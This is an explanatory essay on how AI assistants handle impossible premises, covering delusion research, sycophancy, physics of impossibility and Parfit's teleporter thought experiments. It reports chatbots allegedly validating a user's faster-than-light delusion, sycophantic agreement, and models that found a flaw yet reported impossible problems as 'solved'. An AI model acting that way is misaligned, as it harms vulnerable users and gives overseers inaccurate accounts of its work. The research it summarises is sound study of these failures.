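# How AI Assistants Should Respond to Physically Impossible Scenarios

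## The question and three test cases

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Companies then train these models further to give useful answers. People ask assistants about everyday matters such as tax forms and rashes, but also about situations that could not happen, such as a machine that copies people or a ship that outruns light. They usually want to know what somebody in the situation ought to do. A scenario is physically impossible if the laws of nature, as best understood, rule it out. It is technically impossible if those laws allow it but no existing or foreseeable technology could bring it about. In either case, the assistant has to decide how to treat the premise, which is whatever the reader is meant to take as given.

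Three messages show how much can hang on that:

- (A) "If a teleporter destroys my body and builds an exact copy on Mars, is it wrong to send my child through?"
- (B) "My faster-than-light drive is nearly finished. Should I quit my job and take it to the navy or to investors?"
- (C) "I have a device that picks up my neighbours' thoughts. Is it wrong to keep listening?"

Nothing indicates whether Message C is part of a story, a puzzle or a report of something the writer believes is happening.

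An assistant can respond in three basic ways. It can engage, which means answering within the premise. It can flag, which means telling the user that the premise is impossible or false, whether or not it also answers the question. Or it can treat the premise as a possible sign of delusion and ask about the person instead, such as how they came to the belief, how they have been sleeping, and whether anyone they trust has seen the device. A single reply can combine these, but an assistant that used any one of them for every message would handle some messages badly.

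### The replies tried on each case

The teleporter scenario in message A gives an assistant plenty to engage with. If a person survives only as long as their body does, the parent kills the child, and a new child with the same memories steps out on Mars. If continuity of memory and character is enough, the child has merely travelled in an odd way. A parent who cannot tell which view is right is risking the life of someone too young to consent, and that alone may be a reason not to use the teleporter. Flagging the impossibility adds little, since the word "if" already shows that the writer knows there is no teleporter. Questions about the parent's sleep would baffle or insult nearly everyone who sends this message. The message is a thought experiment, an imagined case that tests a principle, belief or theory. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model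 Claude should behave, lists refusing to engage with clearly hypothetical scenarios or thought experiments as a fault.

Message B presents the drive as real. It is "my" drive, it is "nearly finished", and a real salary depends on the answer. An engaged reply might compare the navy's budget and secrecy rules with the terms investors would want, and every sentence could be sensible while the reply as a whole helped somebody resign for nothing. Flagging looks much better here. The reply would explain that, as far as physicists know, nothing can carry a ship past the speed of light, and advise the writer to keep the job and show the calculations to someone qualified. That would serve a hobbyist who has made a mistake. It might do little for a person whose belief no longer responds to correction, and such people do write to chatbots. *Fatal deception*, an article that draws on lawsuits over chatbots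 and vulnerable users, includes the case of Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity professional who believed he had invented a faster-than-light system called ChronoDrive. A chatbot allegedly validated his belief. But the writer of B may also be a novelist trying out a character's voice. Treating that novelist as possibly deluded would be a false alarm, and false alarms also do harm.

Message C is harder than either. An assistant that engages would probably tell the writer to stop, because thoughts are more private than conversation and the neighbours have not agreed to share theirs. That is a decent start for a novelist or a philosophy student, but it would confirm the belief of someone who sincerely thinks the device works, because "stop listening", though sound moral advice, implies that there is something to hear. Flagging would suit a buyer taken in by a fraudulent gadget but mildly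 annoy the novelist.

Delusion is also a possibility, because clinicians have seen similar beliefs. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a narrative review, cites a meta-analysis that found mind reading among the themes of delusions. Another review, *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, covers patients who felt that their phones or social media platforms were reading their thoughts. The resemblance is loose, because those patients felt that something was listening to them, whereas the writer of C claims to be the one listening. One more sentence from the user might settle the matter.

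### Delusion, psychosis and "AI psychosis"

A delusion is a fixed belief that does not change in response to conflicting evidence. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in the American and international diagnostic manuals, which are nearly the same, except that the international one adds that the belief is not normal in the person's culture. Neither definition mentions impossibility. A man who is wrongly and unshakeably convinced that his sister is poisoning him believes something that could be true. An amateur who thinks she has found a hole in relativity, but drops the idea when a physicist shows her the mistake, believed something impossible without being deluded. Someone who imagines a teleporter in order to ask a question does not believe it exists.

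Psychosis includes hallucinations and disorganised thinking as well as delusions. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes it as a collection of serious symptoms that involve a significant loss of contact with reality. Psychiatrists have often described it as a failure of reality testing, the checking of a belief against evidence and other explanations. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue that this description is too crude because it treats psychosis as either present or absent, when a judgement about it always depends on a person's social and cultural background. They also point out that the major manuals usually leave the word undefined.

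An AI-associated delusion is a delusion that forms, grows or takes its content in conversation with a chatbot, whatever the cause. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) defines the term more narrowly as persistent false beliefs that the user and the chatbot actively build up together over sustained use. The narrower definition is probably better for research into mechanisms, but the wider one is easier to apply because it doesn't require knowing where a belief came from, which a single message seldom shows.

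The press mostly uses the term "AI psychosis", which many clinicians and researchers think is too broad. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who specialises in psychosis, told the Harvard Gazette in *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that news reports had led him to expect a wave of such patients, but it never came. He objects that any case involving AI gets the label. He and his co-authors ask instead what part the chatbot played. It may have triggered symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, which Torous thinks is very rare, or made an existing illness worse. It may have helped build a story that led the user into risky acts. Or it may be the subject of the delusion, as when someone already developing schizophrenia decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop that person's illness.

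The symptoms also fit the label poorly. Au Yeung and colleagues note that in the cases reported so far, delusions dominate, hallucinations are rare and classical thought disorder is not prominent. For similar reasons, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses "AI delusions" instead, a term for a symptom rather than a diagnosis. Some definitions are broader. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) includes the onset or worsening of any adverse psychological or psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged use of AI. Nielsen and Osler object that this would seem to include worse insomnia in a person with an anxiety disorder, even though that person's grasp of reality is intact. They also object to the variant "AI-induced psychosis" because it names a cause that nobody has established, and they compare it to speaking of "job loss psychosis". They worry as well that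 users who fear the word "psychosis" will hide what they are going through from family and doctors.

The label can be useful. Nielsen and Osler grant that an alarming phrase puts pressure on companies that face little regulation, and Au Yeung and colleagues think a recognised name might prompt clinicians to ask new patients about chatbots. But neither use helps much with choosing a reply to message B. That choice depends on one belief about one drive, and on whether the person who holds that belief could still give it up, so "delusion" is the more useful word.

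### What an assistant has to go on

A chatbot reads the conversation so far every time it answers. By default, developers send the model the full history with each new request (Anthropic, *Using the Messages API*), and each reply becomes part of the input for later ones (Anthropic, *Understanding the context window*). If an early reply treated the drive in message B as a real engineering project, the model is still reading that reply fifty messages later. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models real conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. A further hundred earlier messages raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour in the replies by about four percentage points, beyond what the content of the earlier chatbot replies could explain. History can also help. If the user mentioned a novel at the start, that mostly settles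 how to interpret message C.

Chatbots also tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with, praise or mirror the user at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation is that companies train models on human ratings of their replies. If raters favour replies that match the user's premise, the scoring system that learns from those ratings rewards agreement, and training a model against that score amplifies the tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this process. The explanation is plausible, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) points out that researchers have widely repeated it without explicitly testing it, and examines at which stage of training sycophancy first appears.

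Researchers know more about what happens inside a model once the user has voiced an opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that the opinion enters the model's processing early and then biases which answer the model retrieves. When they disabled the few components that carry the opinion, sycophancy fell substantially and factual accuracy stayed largely intact. This suggests that the model often has the right answer available but the user's opinion leads it to give a different one.

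*Lost in Delusion* (2026) distinguishes framing sycophancy, which is accepting a user's premises without challenge, from emotional affirmation. Framing sycophancy is the kind that matters most for impossible scenarios. According to the paper, each turn in a delusional conversation that leaves the belief unchallenged makes a later safety intervention harder. But the writer of message A wants the assistant to accept the premise without challenge. Training a model to contest every false premise would make it safer for some writers of message B but useless for philosophy.

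An assistant usually has only text to judge who is writing, while a doctor can look at a patient, wait, or phone a relative. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves. Context sometimes helps. A business that builds a product on Claude can state in its instructions that users may be emotionally vulnerable, and a request with no such instructions more likely comes from a developer running tests. When context isn't enough, Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message and asking which reply would be best across all of them, which makes the choice more like setting a policy than guessing about one person. This is easy for message A, because almost everyone sending it is curious, but for B and C the best reply depends on how many of the 1,000 mean what they wrote.

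### Reasoning inside the scenario, speaking to the person

Impossible scenarios raise two questions that need separate answers. One is whether the model should reason differently within the scenario because it is impossible. Perhaps moral judgements about exact copies deserve less trust than judgements about surgery or adoption, or perhaps a principle that fails in an impossible case is just as wrong as one that fails in an ordinary case. The other is whether the model should respond differently to the user, by adding a correction, asking what they mean or setting the question aside.

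The answers can differ. In message C, the case against eavesdropping may be the same whether the neighbours are fictional or live next door, but the right thing to say to a novelist could harm somebody who hears voices through the wall. Message A is the opposite case. Hardly anyone would want a change of tone towards the parent, but a philosopher might well doubt whether intuitions about teleporters have any value. Message B mixes the imagined and the real in one sentence, because the choice between the navy and investors exists only in the scenario but the job is real.

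## Kinds of impossibility, and how well people and models tell them apart

A teleporter, a faster-than-light drive and a thought-reading device all seem impossible, but for different reasons, and an assistant that flags one of them has to give the right reason. Logical impossibility is the strictest kind. A married bachelor is a contradiction, so no change in the laws of nature would produce one. Physical impossibility is weaker, because a universe with other laws might allow what ours rules out. Something is technically impossible when the laws of nature allow it but the equipment for it doesn't exist. Winning a national lottery twice is only improbable, because it takes luck but no new physics or equipment.

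The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *A Response*, drew a similar line when he defended his use of science fiction. His main example was a machine that records the state of every cell in a person's body, destroys the body and builds a replica somewhere else, such as Mars. He granted that nobody will ever make an exact copy of a brain, but called this "merely technically impossible". He thought floating iron, an example from his critic Grant Gillett, was "deeply impossible". Parfit defined neither term and gave no physics. Floating iron looks like a physical impossibility, because solid iron is nearly eight times as dense as water and a metal light enough to float would hardly be iron. The contrast mattered to Parfit because he agreed with Gillett that if we imagine away too many of the natural facts a concept depends on, the concept may no longer apply.

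### Sorting the hard cases

The usual examples of "impossible technology" are spread over all of these categories, and several fall into more than one.

Perpetual motion is the most secure case of physical impossibility. A machine that puts out more energy than it takes in would violate the conservation of energy, which physicists have tested in everything from steam engines to particle collisions. A subtler design conserves energy but runs only on heat from its surroundings, like a ship that powers itself by cooling the sea. That violates the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of an isolated system does not fall. The second law is statistical. The chance that entropy falls by an amount ΔS through random motion is roughly e^(−ΔS/k), where k is Boltzmann's constant, an extremely small number. The chance of gaining one joule, about enough to lift an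 apple by a metre, from heat at room temperature is one in a number with roughly 10^20 digits. Strictly speaking, that makes the machine improbable rather than impossible, but the distinction seems to have no practical value.

Under relativity, a ship cannot accelerate past the speed of light because its energy, mc²/√(1 − v²/c²), grows without limit as its speed v approaches the speed of light c. A faster-than-light signal raises a different problem, because observers in relative motion would disagree about whether it arrived after it left. If the signal travels at ten times the speed of light, an observer moving in the same direction at more than a tenth of light speed would find that it arrived before it left. If two ships moving apart fast enough carried such transmitters, one could receive a reply before it sent its question. So unless relativity fails, a faster-than-light drive would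 also allow time travel.

In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre used general relativity to describe a spacetime in which space contracts in front of a ship and expands behind it. The ship never outruns the light near it, but the bubble around it can cross a distance in less time than light would take outside. This is a genuine solution of Einstein's equations, but that doesn't mean it could be built. The equations link the geometry of spacetime to the matter and energy in it, so a physicist can write down almost any geometry and then work out what it would have to contain. Alcubierre's needs negative energy, which quantum theory allows only in small amounts and under tight limits. Michael Pfenning and Larry Ford calculated in 1997 that, within those limits, a bubble big enough for a ship would need negative energy equivalent to more than the mass of the visible universe. In 2024 Jared Fuchs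 and colleagues published a warp solution that needs only ordinary matter, but its bubble moves slower than light. If the writer of message B mentions Alcubierre, an assistant should not reply that no such physics exists, even though it offers no route to a drive that is "nearly finished".

Some time travel into the future already happens. Moving clocks run slow, so astronauts who spend six months on the International Space Station come home about five thousandths of a second younger than if they had stayed on the ground. Jumping a century ahead would take a ship that flies close to the speed of light, which is impossible with current technology. Physicists are less sure about travel into the past. Kurt Gödel showed in 1949 that general relativity has solutions with paths that loop back to their own past, although the rotating universe he described is not ours. Stephen Hawking conjectured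 in 1992 that physics always prevents such loops from forming, but nobody has proved it. Changing the past would involve a contradiction, since a traveller who prevented her own birth would both have been born and not have been born. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1976 that a traveller could still visit the past without contradiction if whatever she did there was already part of history.

Parfit's label "technically impossible" needs the most care when applied to brain copying. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and at least a hundred trillion connections. Researchers have mapped the full wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, by slicing up a dead one. No known law stops them from doing the same with a human brain, so the label seems right at the level of cells and connections.

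If "exact" means the full quantum state of every particle, however, a law does apply. By the no-cloning theorem, which William Wootters, Wojciech Zurek and Dennis Dieks published in 1982, no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state and keep the original. Quantum processes preserve the overlap between two states, a number s that is 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart and 1 if they are the same. Putting each of two possible originals beside the same blank leaves their overlap at s. Copying would turn each original and its blank into a matching pair, and the overlap between the two pairs would be s². The process can preserve the overlap only if s = s², which is true only when s is 0 or 1, so no machine can copy both originals when s is between 0 and 1.

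The no-cloning theorem may matter less here than it seems to, because it prohibits copying an unknown state but not moving one. Quantum teleportation, which Charles Bennett and colleagues proposed in 1993 and laboratories have since carried out with single particles, transfers an unknown state and destroys the original. The teleporter in message A also destroys the body, so the theorem is no obstacle to it, though it would be an obstacle to Parfit's variant in which the original person survives and meets the replica. Parfit's machine also makes a recording, and no measurement can fully determine an unknown quantum state, so even his simpler version would have to be redesigned to work like Bennett's.

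A person probably doesn't depend on that much detail. Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that quantum superpositions in neurons break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a neuron takes around a thousandth of a second to fire. People also survive a constant reshuffling of their atoms. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff defend the minority view that consciousness depends on quantum states inside neurons. If they are right, a good enough copy might be physically impossible.

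Whether a device can read thoughts depends partly on where it is. Some thought reading already works with a cooperative person in a scanner. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin trained decoders on 16 hours of brain scans per volunteer and recovered the gist of stories that the volunteers heard or silently imagined. A decoder trained on one person failed on another, and volunteers could defeat a decoder by thinking about something else. In 2025 a Stanford team decoded imagined sentences from electrodes in the brains of people with paralysis.

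Reading thoughts through a wall is much harder. Just outside the skull, the brain's magnetic field is hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's, and over five metres it weakens by very roughly another factor of a million. No physical law prevents some trace of the field from reaching the flat next door, so the device in message C is probably technically impossible. If the writer claimed to hear the neighbours' thoughts without a device, that would be physically impossible, because no known force could carry them.

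### How people and language models sort events

People can sort simple events into categories like these without knowing much physics. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 everyday phrases, such as "baking a cake inside", with four endings each. They asked 149 American adults to label the resulting events as probable, improbable, impossible or nonsense, and 50 to rate how likely each event was on a slider. The "inconceivable" endings use an abstract thing where the verb needs a physical one, so they are closer to nonsense than to contradiction.

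| Category | Example ending | Labels that matched the category | Mean likelihood (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

Participants clearly separated impossible events, such as the freezer, from inconceivable ones, such as the sigh. But their likelihood ratings for the two kinds were statistically indistinguishable, so they were not relying on a feeling that one was slightly likelier. The boundaries were also blurry, since participants called the impossible events nonsense 24% of the time and improbable 12% of the time.

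Hu and colleagues then tested five language models on the same phrases: three sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They measured each ending's surprisal, −log P(ending | phrase), which is high when a model gives the ending a low probability. On average, every model ranked the categories in the expected order, with probable endings the least surprising and inconceivable ones the most. A baseline that only counted word sequences in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) did not separate the categories, which suggests the models had learned more than which words tend to occur together.

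Models did much worse on a harder test. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested them on pairs of sentences that differed in one word, and counted a model as right if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. Models did very well when the possible event was also typical. In the harder pairs, the possible event was odd and the impossible sentence ended in a word that suited the topic. For example, the impossible sentence said that a car "was given a parking ticket by the brake", and the possible one said "by the explorer". On 154 such pairs in English, models from ten families, including Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen, scored between 16.8% and 42.6%, while guessing would score 50%. Larger models did no better, and the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored lowest. These were base models, which have had no training as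 assistants. The impossible sentences also all gave a lifeless object a role that needs a living thing, so they are more like baking a cake inside a sigh than like perpetual motion.

### Why probability and internal representation disagree

A model's internal state can contain a distinction that is unclear from its probabilities. As a model reads, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of sentences from *Shades of Zero*, such as one describing a probable event and one describing an impossible event, and recorded the list at each sentence's final full stop. They subtracted one list from the other and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction that separates the two kinds of event. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's list lay further along this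 direction.

In Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models with at least two billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probability on sentences from other experiments. It worked reliably on pairs like the brake and explorer sentences, where probability was systematically misleading. Results for smaller models were mixed.

The directions also tracked human opinion. Only 5% of people thought that a person could clean a cloud. A statistical model built on Gemma 2's internal directions predicted 9%, while one built on its sentence probabilities predicted 57%. Likewise, only 5% thought that a person could stay awake for five years, and the two models predicted 25% and 60%, respectively.

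The measures disagree because a sentence's probability reflects everything that affects which word comes next, including topic, grammar, word frequency and what people bother to write down. "Brake" is likely in a sentence about cars, however the word is used, and faster-than-light starships are common in fiction. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, looked for a distinctive mark of bad grammar and found that it was similarly mixed with other influences. Across eight models, grammatical sentences with odd meanings had higher surprisal than ungrammatical ones. Averaging over many pairs, as Lepori and colleagues did, cancels much of the effect of topic and word choice, because these vary from pair to pair while the difference in possibility stays.

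Lepori and colleagues have preliminary evidence that a model can use a distinction found inside it, which finding the distinction alone does not show. When they added the "impossible" direction while a small Gemma 2 completed "Someone fixed the car with a", the endings changed from ones such as "screwdriver" to "broken mirror".

Logical impossibility may show the same gap between what a model represents and what it answers. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to label 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. The model chose "paradox" 58 times, including for 8 of the 17 harmless controls. Its answers separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, while a simple classifier that read its internal state reached 0.79. This evidence is only suggestive,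 because it comes from one small model and a small set of statements.

### Newer models and impossible problems

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. More recent tests use current assistants and grade their whole replies. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems that each had a sound version and an impossible one. In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push but not pull, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows that end sinking. The prompt did not warn that anything might be wrong, and each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve".

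GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 7, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 only 2. Skill at mechanics doesn't fully explain the gap. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems, even though it solved fewer problems than Opus 4.8 in a separate set of valid ones.

The failures of three other recent models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) are more relevant to chatbots. Together they failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but 11 then answered a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". Someone who read the whole reply would learn of the flaw, but a program that read only the status would not. When Yang and Wang offered the status "flawed" instead and asked for an explanation, three of four retested models rejected significantly more impossible problems. Three of the four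 also solved fewer of the sound problems.

Everyday problems can be harder for models than engineering ones. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 1,145 requests that hide an impossibility under numbers and practical details, such as planning how to carry water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to plan around it in 54.8% of cases, and the worst, MiniMax-M2.7, in 8.8%. The researchers kept the items that made models fail, so these figures are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. They also took cases in which four of the models had recognised the impossibility but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the answers were correct, so the models had the knowledge but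 the form of the request kept them from acting on it.

Technical polish may make this worse. *PhysDox* (2026) tests whether models can spot unworkable designs for experiments with body sensors. It describes a "scaffold bias", in which models treat a complete, expert-looking procedure as a sign that the physics works. The writer of message B might well attach pages of equations and a parts list, which could trigger the same bias.

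### Wrong verdicts of "impossible"

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and deny something true. A model's training data stops at some date, and a dramatic event after that date can look like a hoax. US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. That morning, Wired asked several chatbots about it for *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* (2026). Gemini and Claude confirmed the capture. ChatGPT denied it, and so did Perplexity, a service built around web search.

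Evidence from the user doesn't always help. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's new Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. TechCrunch's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025, and hilarity ensued* (2025) reports that the model dismissed the news articles and images he showed it as AI-generated fakes. It accepted the date once Karpathy turned on its search tool, which he had left off. The suspicion had some basis, because people do try to fool chatbots with fake articles. But the model wrongly treated an event's absence from its training data as evidence against the event, when the data could not have contained it.

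A mathematical example dates from October 2026. The standard logic problem 3-SAT is to determine whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed around 1999, was the conjecture that cleverer methods could slow this exponential growth but never escape it. Formally, the conjecture was that, for some constant δ > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest cases. Computer scientists based many other results on this assumption. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation by its AI, together with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted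 its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

Suppose a user had announced in 2025 that they had found such an algorithm with a chatbot's help, and that it would overturn a foundation of computer science. They would have sounded deluded, much like the users in chat logs who claim great discoveries. They would have been right that a fast algorithm exists but almost certainly wrong that they had found one, and a person can hold a true belief in a way that no evidence could change. Still, an assistant that answered "that is impossible" would have told them something false. It would have been accurate, and no less cautious, to say that most experts expected no such algorithm and that someone should check the proof.

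The hypothesis was a conjecture that experts believed largely because decades of effort had produced no counterexample, and a single algorithm refuted it. A law such as the conservation of energy is supported by an enormous number of measurements, and any theory that replaces today's physics will have to reproduce them, as relativity reproduces Newton's results at low speeds.

Supposed laws of physics do sometimes turn out to be false, but usually in areas nobody has tested. Until the mid-1950s physicists assumed that the laws of nature are the same for any process and its mirror image. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that no one had tested this for the weak nuclear force, and an experiment led by Chien-Shiung Wu soon showed that it was false for that force. A perpetual motion machine in a garage works with magnets, motors and heat, which physicists have tested about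 as thoroughly as anything, so a surprise there is unlikely. Hawking's claim that loops in time can never form is much more like the hypothesis about 3-SAT. An assistant can reasonably say "no" to the garage machine and "probably not, but nobody has proved it" to the loop.

Judgements of technical impossibility go out of date fastest. A model whose training data ended in 2020 would have had good reason to call the Texas decoder science fiction.

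### What web search can repair

Web search fixes the simplest of these errors. A model that looks up Maduro or 3-SAT will find out what happened, and it can check whether an article that a user has pasted in is real. But a model may not search when it treats a claim as obviously false. In the first hours after an event, there may be little to find, or the reports may conflict. Search also returns bad material, such as the many pages that promote free-energy machines, so a model still needs some physics to judge which pages to trust.

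Search helps least with private claims. For message B, search can find Alcubierre's paper and the objections to it, but no page describes the machine in the writer's workshop. For message C, search can show what brain scanners do and that no published device works through a wall, but not what the writer has or whether they believe it works.

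## What an impossible case can show in ethics

The writer of message A already knows that teleporters do not exist and wants to know whether it would be wrong to put a child in one, so a search would help little. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions are worth answering. Some think that imagining an impossible machine can expose a mistake in what people believe about ordinary life. Others doubt that anyone can learn about right and wrong from a choice that nobody will ever face.

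### How an invented case works as an argument

Philosophers mostly use invented cases to challenge a general belief. *Fanciful Examples* (Stoner and Swartwood, 2017) describes this as part of wide reflective equilibrium, a method that goes back to John Rawls. The method starts from three kinds of belief: judgments about particular cases, general principles that explain those judgments, and background knowledge about people and the world. Philosophers then look for conflicts among these beliefs, revise whichever one is less credible, and repeat. They may have to give up any of the beliefs, including the judgment about the case.

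An invented case can deliberately create a conflict between a moral principle and a judgment about what someone may do. Many people believe that if a fetus has a right to life, that right outweighs the pregnant woman's right to decide what happens to her body. Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged this belief in 1971 with a story: music lovers kidnap you and connect your bloodstream to that of a famous violinist, who will recover if you stay connected for nine months and die if you don't. Most readers judge that you may disconnect yourself. The violinist also has a right to life, so if these readers are correct, that right doesn't always outweigh another person's right to control their own body.

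A reader who holds both beliefs can decide that you must stay connected after all, give up the principle, as Thomson recommends, or look for a relevant difference between the violinist and a fetus. Much of the later debate has been about such differences. The kidnapping makes the story more like pregnancy after rape than like other pregnancies, and disconnecting lets the violinist die of his illness, whereas some methods of abortion kill the fetus directly. The story makes one common argument against abortion much harder to defend without further argument, but it doesn't settle the ethics of abortion.

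### The teleporter and the Branch Line

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used a teleporter to separate two kinds of continuity that normally occur together. Physical continuity means that enough of a person's brain goes on existing as the brain of a living person. Psychological continuity depends on memory, intention and character, and consists of overlapping chains of strong connections. In the case of memory, one day is strongly connected to the next if there are at least half as many direct links between them as in most actual lives. A woman of eighty who remembers nothing of being five can still be psychologically continuous with that girl through all the days in between.

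People who wake up with yesterday's memories also wake up with yesterday's brain, so we can't tell from ordinary survival which of the two they care about. In a persistent vegetative state, the body lives on without the psychology, but no patient's psychology has ever continued without the brain.

The teleporter provides psychological continuity without physical continuity. Its scanner destroys Parfit's brain on Earth, and the replica on Mars has all of his memories, and even the cut from that morning's shave, but a brain made of new matter. Whether Parfit has travelled or died depends on which kind of continuity survival requires. Readers disagree about this, and so do professional philosophers. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 40% of philosophers said that such a machine kills its user and about 35% said that the user survives.

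Parfit then changes one detail. In what he calls the Branch-Line Case, a newer scanner leaves him alive on Earth but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. He talks by video to his replica, who promises to look after his children and finish his book. The argument runs as follows:

1. The replica is not Parfit. They are two people in two places, and when one pinches himself the other feels nothing.
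2. The replica's memories, character and intentions nevertheless match Parfit's just as well as they did when the scanner destroyed the original.
3. If what matters in survival is that somebody alive in the future will be him, Parfit's prospect is nearly as bad as ordinary death.
4. If psychological continuity is what matters, his prospect is about as good as ordinary survival.

Parfit accepts the fourth statement, although he admitted in his reply to Gillett that he would find it hard to believe in the dying man's place. The story brings out the disagreement, but to resolve it he relies mainly on another case, in which surgeons divide a brain and put each half into a new body. Suppose that you would survive if only one half of your brain survived the operation. If both halves do, two people wake up with equal claims to be you. You cannot be both, because they are two different people, and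 nothing favours either one, so neither is you. But your relation to each is exactly what it would have been if the other half had failed, and in that case you would have survived. It is hard to believe that you die just because both halves survive. Parfit concludes that identity is not what we should care about.

Real surgery supports part of this. Parfit, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, discusses epilepsy patients whose surgeons had cut the fibres joining the two halves of the brain. In his simplified version of the tests psychologists ran on them, the patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right, and writes with each hand that there is only one colour. Asked which colour it is, the patient writes "red" with one hand and "blue" with the other. So consciousness can lose its unity in actual people. But these patients still have one body and one past,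 so the tests can't show what matters when psychology continues without the body.

The argument also has moral consequences. Suppose that Parfit committed a crime before he was scanned, and a court convicts the replica. The replica protests that he didn't exist at the time, and most people would agree with him. But on Parfit's view, being the same person consists only in physical and psychological connections. The replica has all the psychological ones and lacks only their normal cause, a continuing brain, which seems too slight a difference to make him innocent. People who call him innocent because he "is not Parfit" must believe in a deeper fact of identity, and Parfit argues that there is none. If guilt requires that fact, nobody deserves punishment for anything. A reader can avoid this conclusion by holding that the replica is guilty or that the brain matters to guilt, but each option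 has a difficulty that an ordinary trial would not reveal.

Thomson could have used a real case. In 1978 a Pennsylvania court heard that Robert McFall would probably die without bone marrow from his cousin, David Shimp, who refused to donate it. The judge called the refusal morally indefensible but would not order the transplant. That case tests nearly the same principle as Thomson's violinist example, whereas no real case could have replaced the Branch-Line Case.

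### Objections to the method

Kathleen Wilkes, in *Real People* (1988), and Grant Gillett objected that our concepts don't cover cases like this. The concept of a person developed in a world where people never split or get copied, and the rules for using it depend on that fact. The teleporter story removes that fact, so a reader who says that the replica is or isn't Parfit has no rules to follow. Daniel Dennett made a similar point in 1996 by asking whether a cow's offspring would be a shark if it matched a shark atom for atom. A biologist would probably take the question for a joke, because ancestry is part of what makes an animal a shark.

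Parfit granted Gillett this much, but pointed out that readers of the teleporter case have strong convictions about whether they would wake up on Mars. He wanted to examine those convictions rather than the meaning of a word. This is a good answer if the aim is to find out what people believe about themselves. It helps less in deciding whether the replica really is Parfit, since a strong conviction may be only a habit carried over from normal life. Parfit could accept this limit, because he thinks the convictions are mistaken and the question is sometimes empty. He compares it to a question about a defunct club that people revive with the same name and rules. Once we know what they did, there is nothing more to learn by asking whether they restarted the old club or founded a new one just like it.

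Wagner (2022), in *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, accepts invented cases that are consistent with the facts about actual people. One example comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. A general remembers being a brave young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. If memory alone made someone the same person, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, yet the general would not be the boy. This contradiction refutes the simple memory theory without relying on imaginary technology. But Wagner rejects cases that involve teleporters and brain transplants. He argues that if people could split, we would have developed a different concept of a person. He also cites evidence that a person's psychology depends on the whole body, so that in real people psychological continuity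 never occurs without biological continuity.

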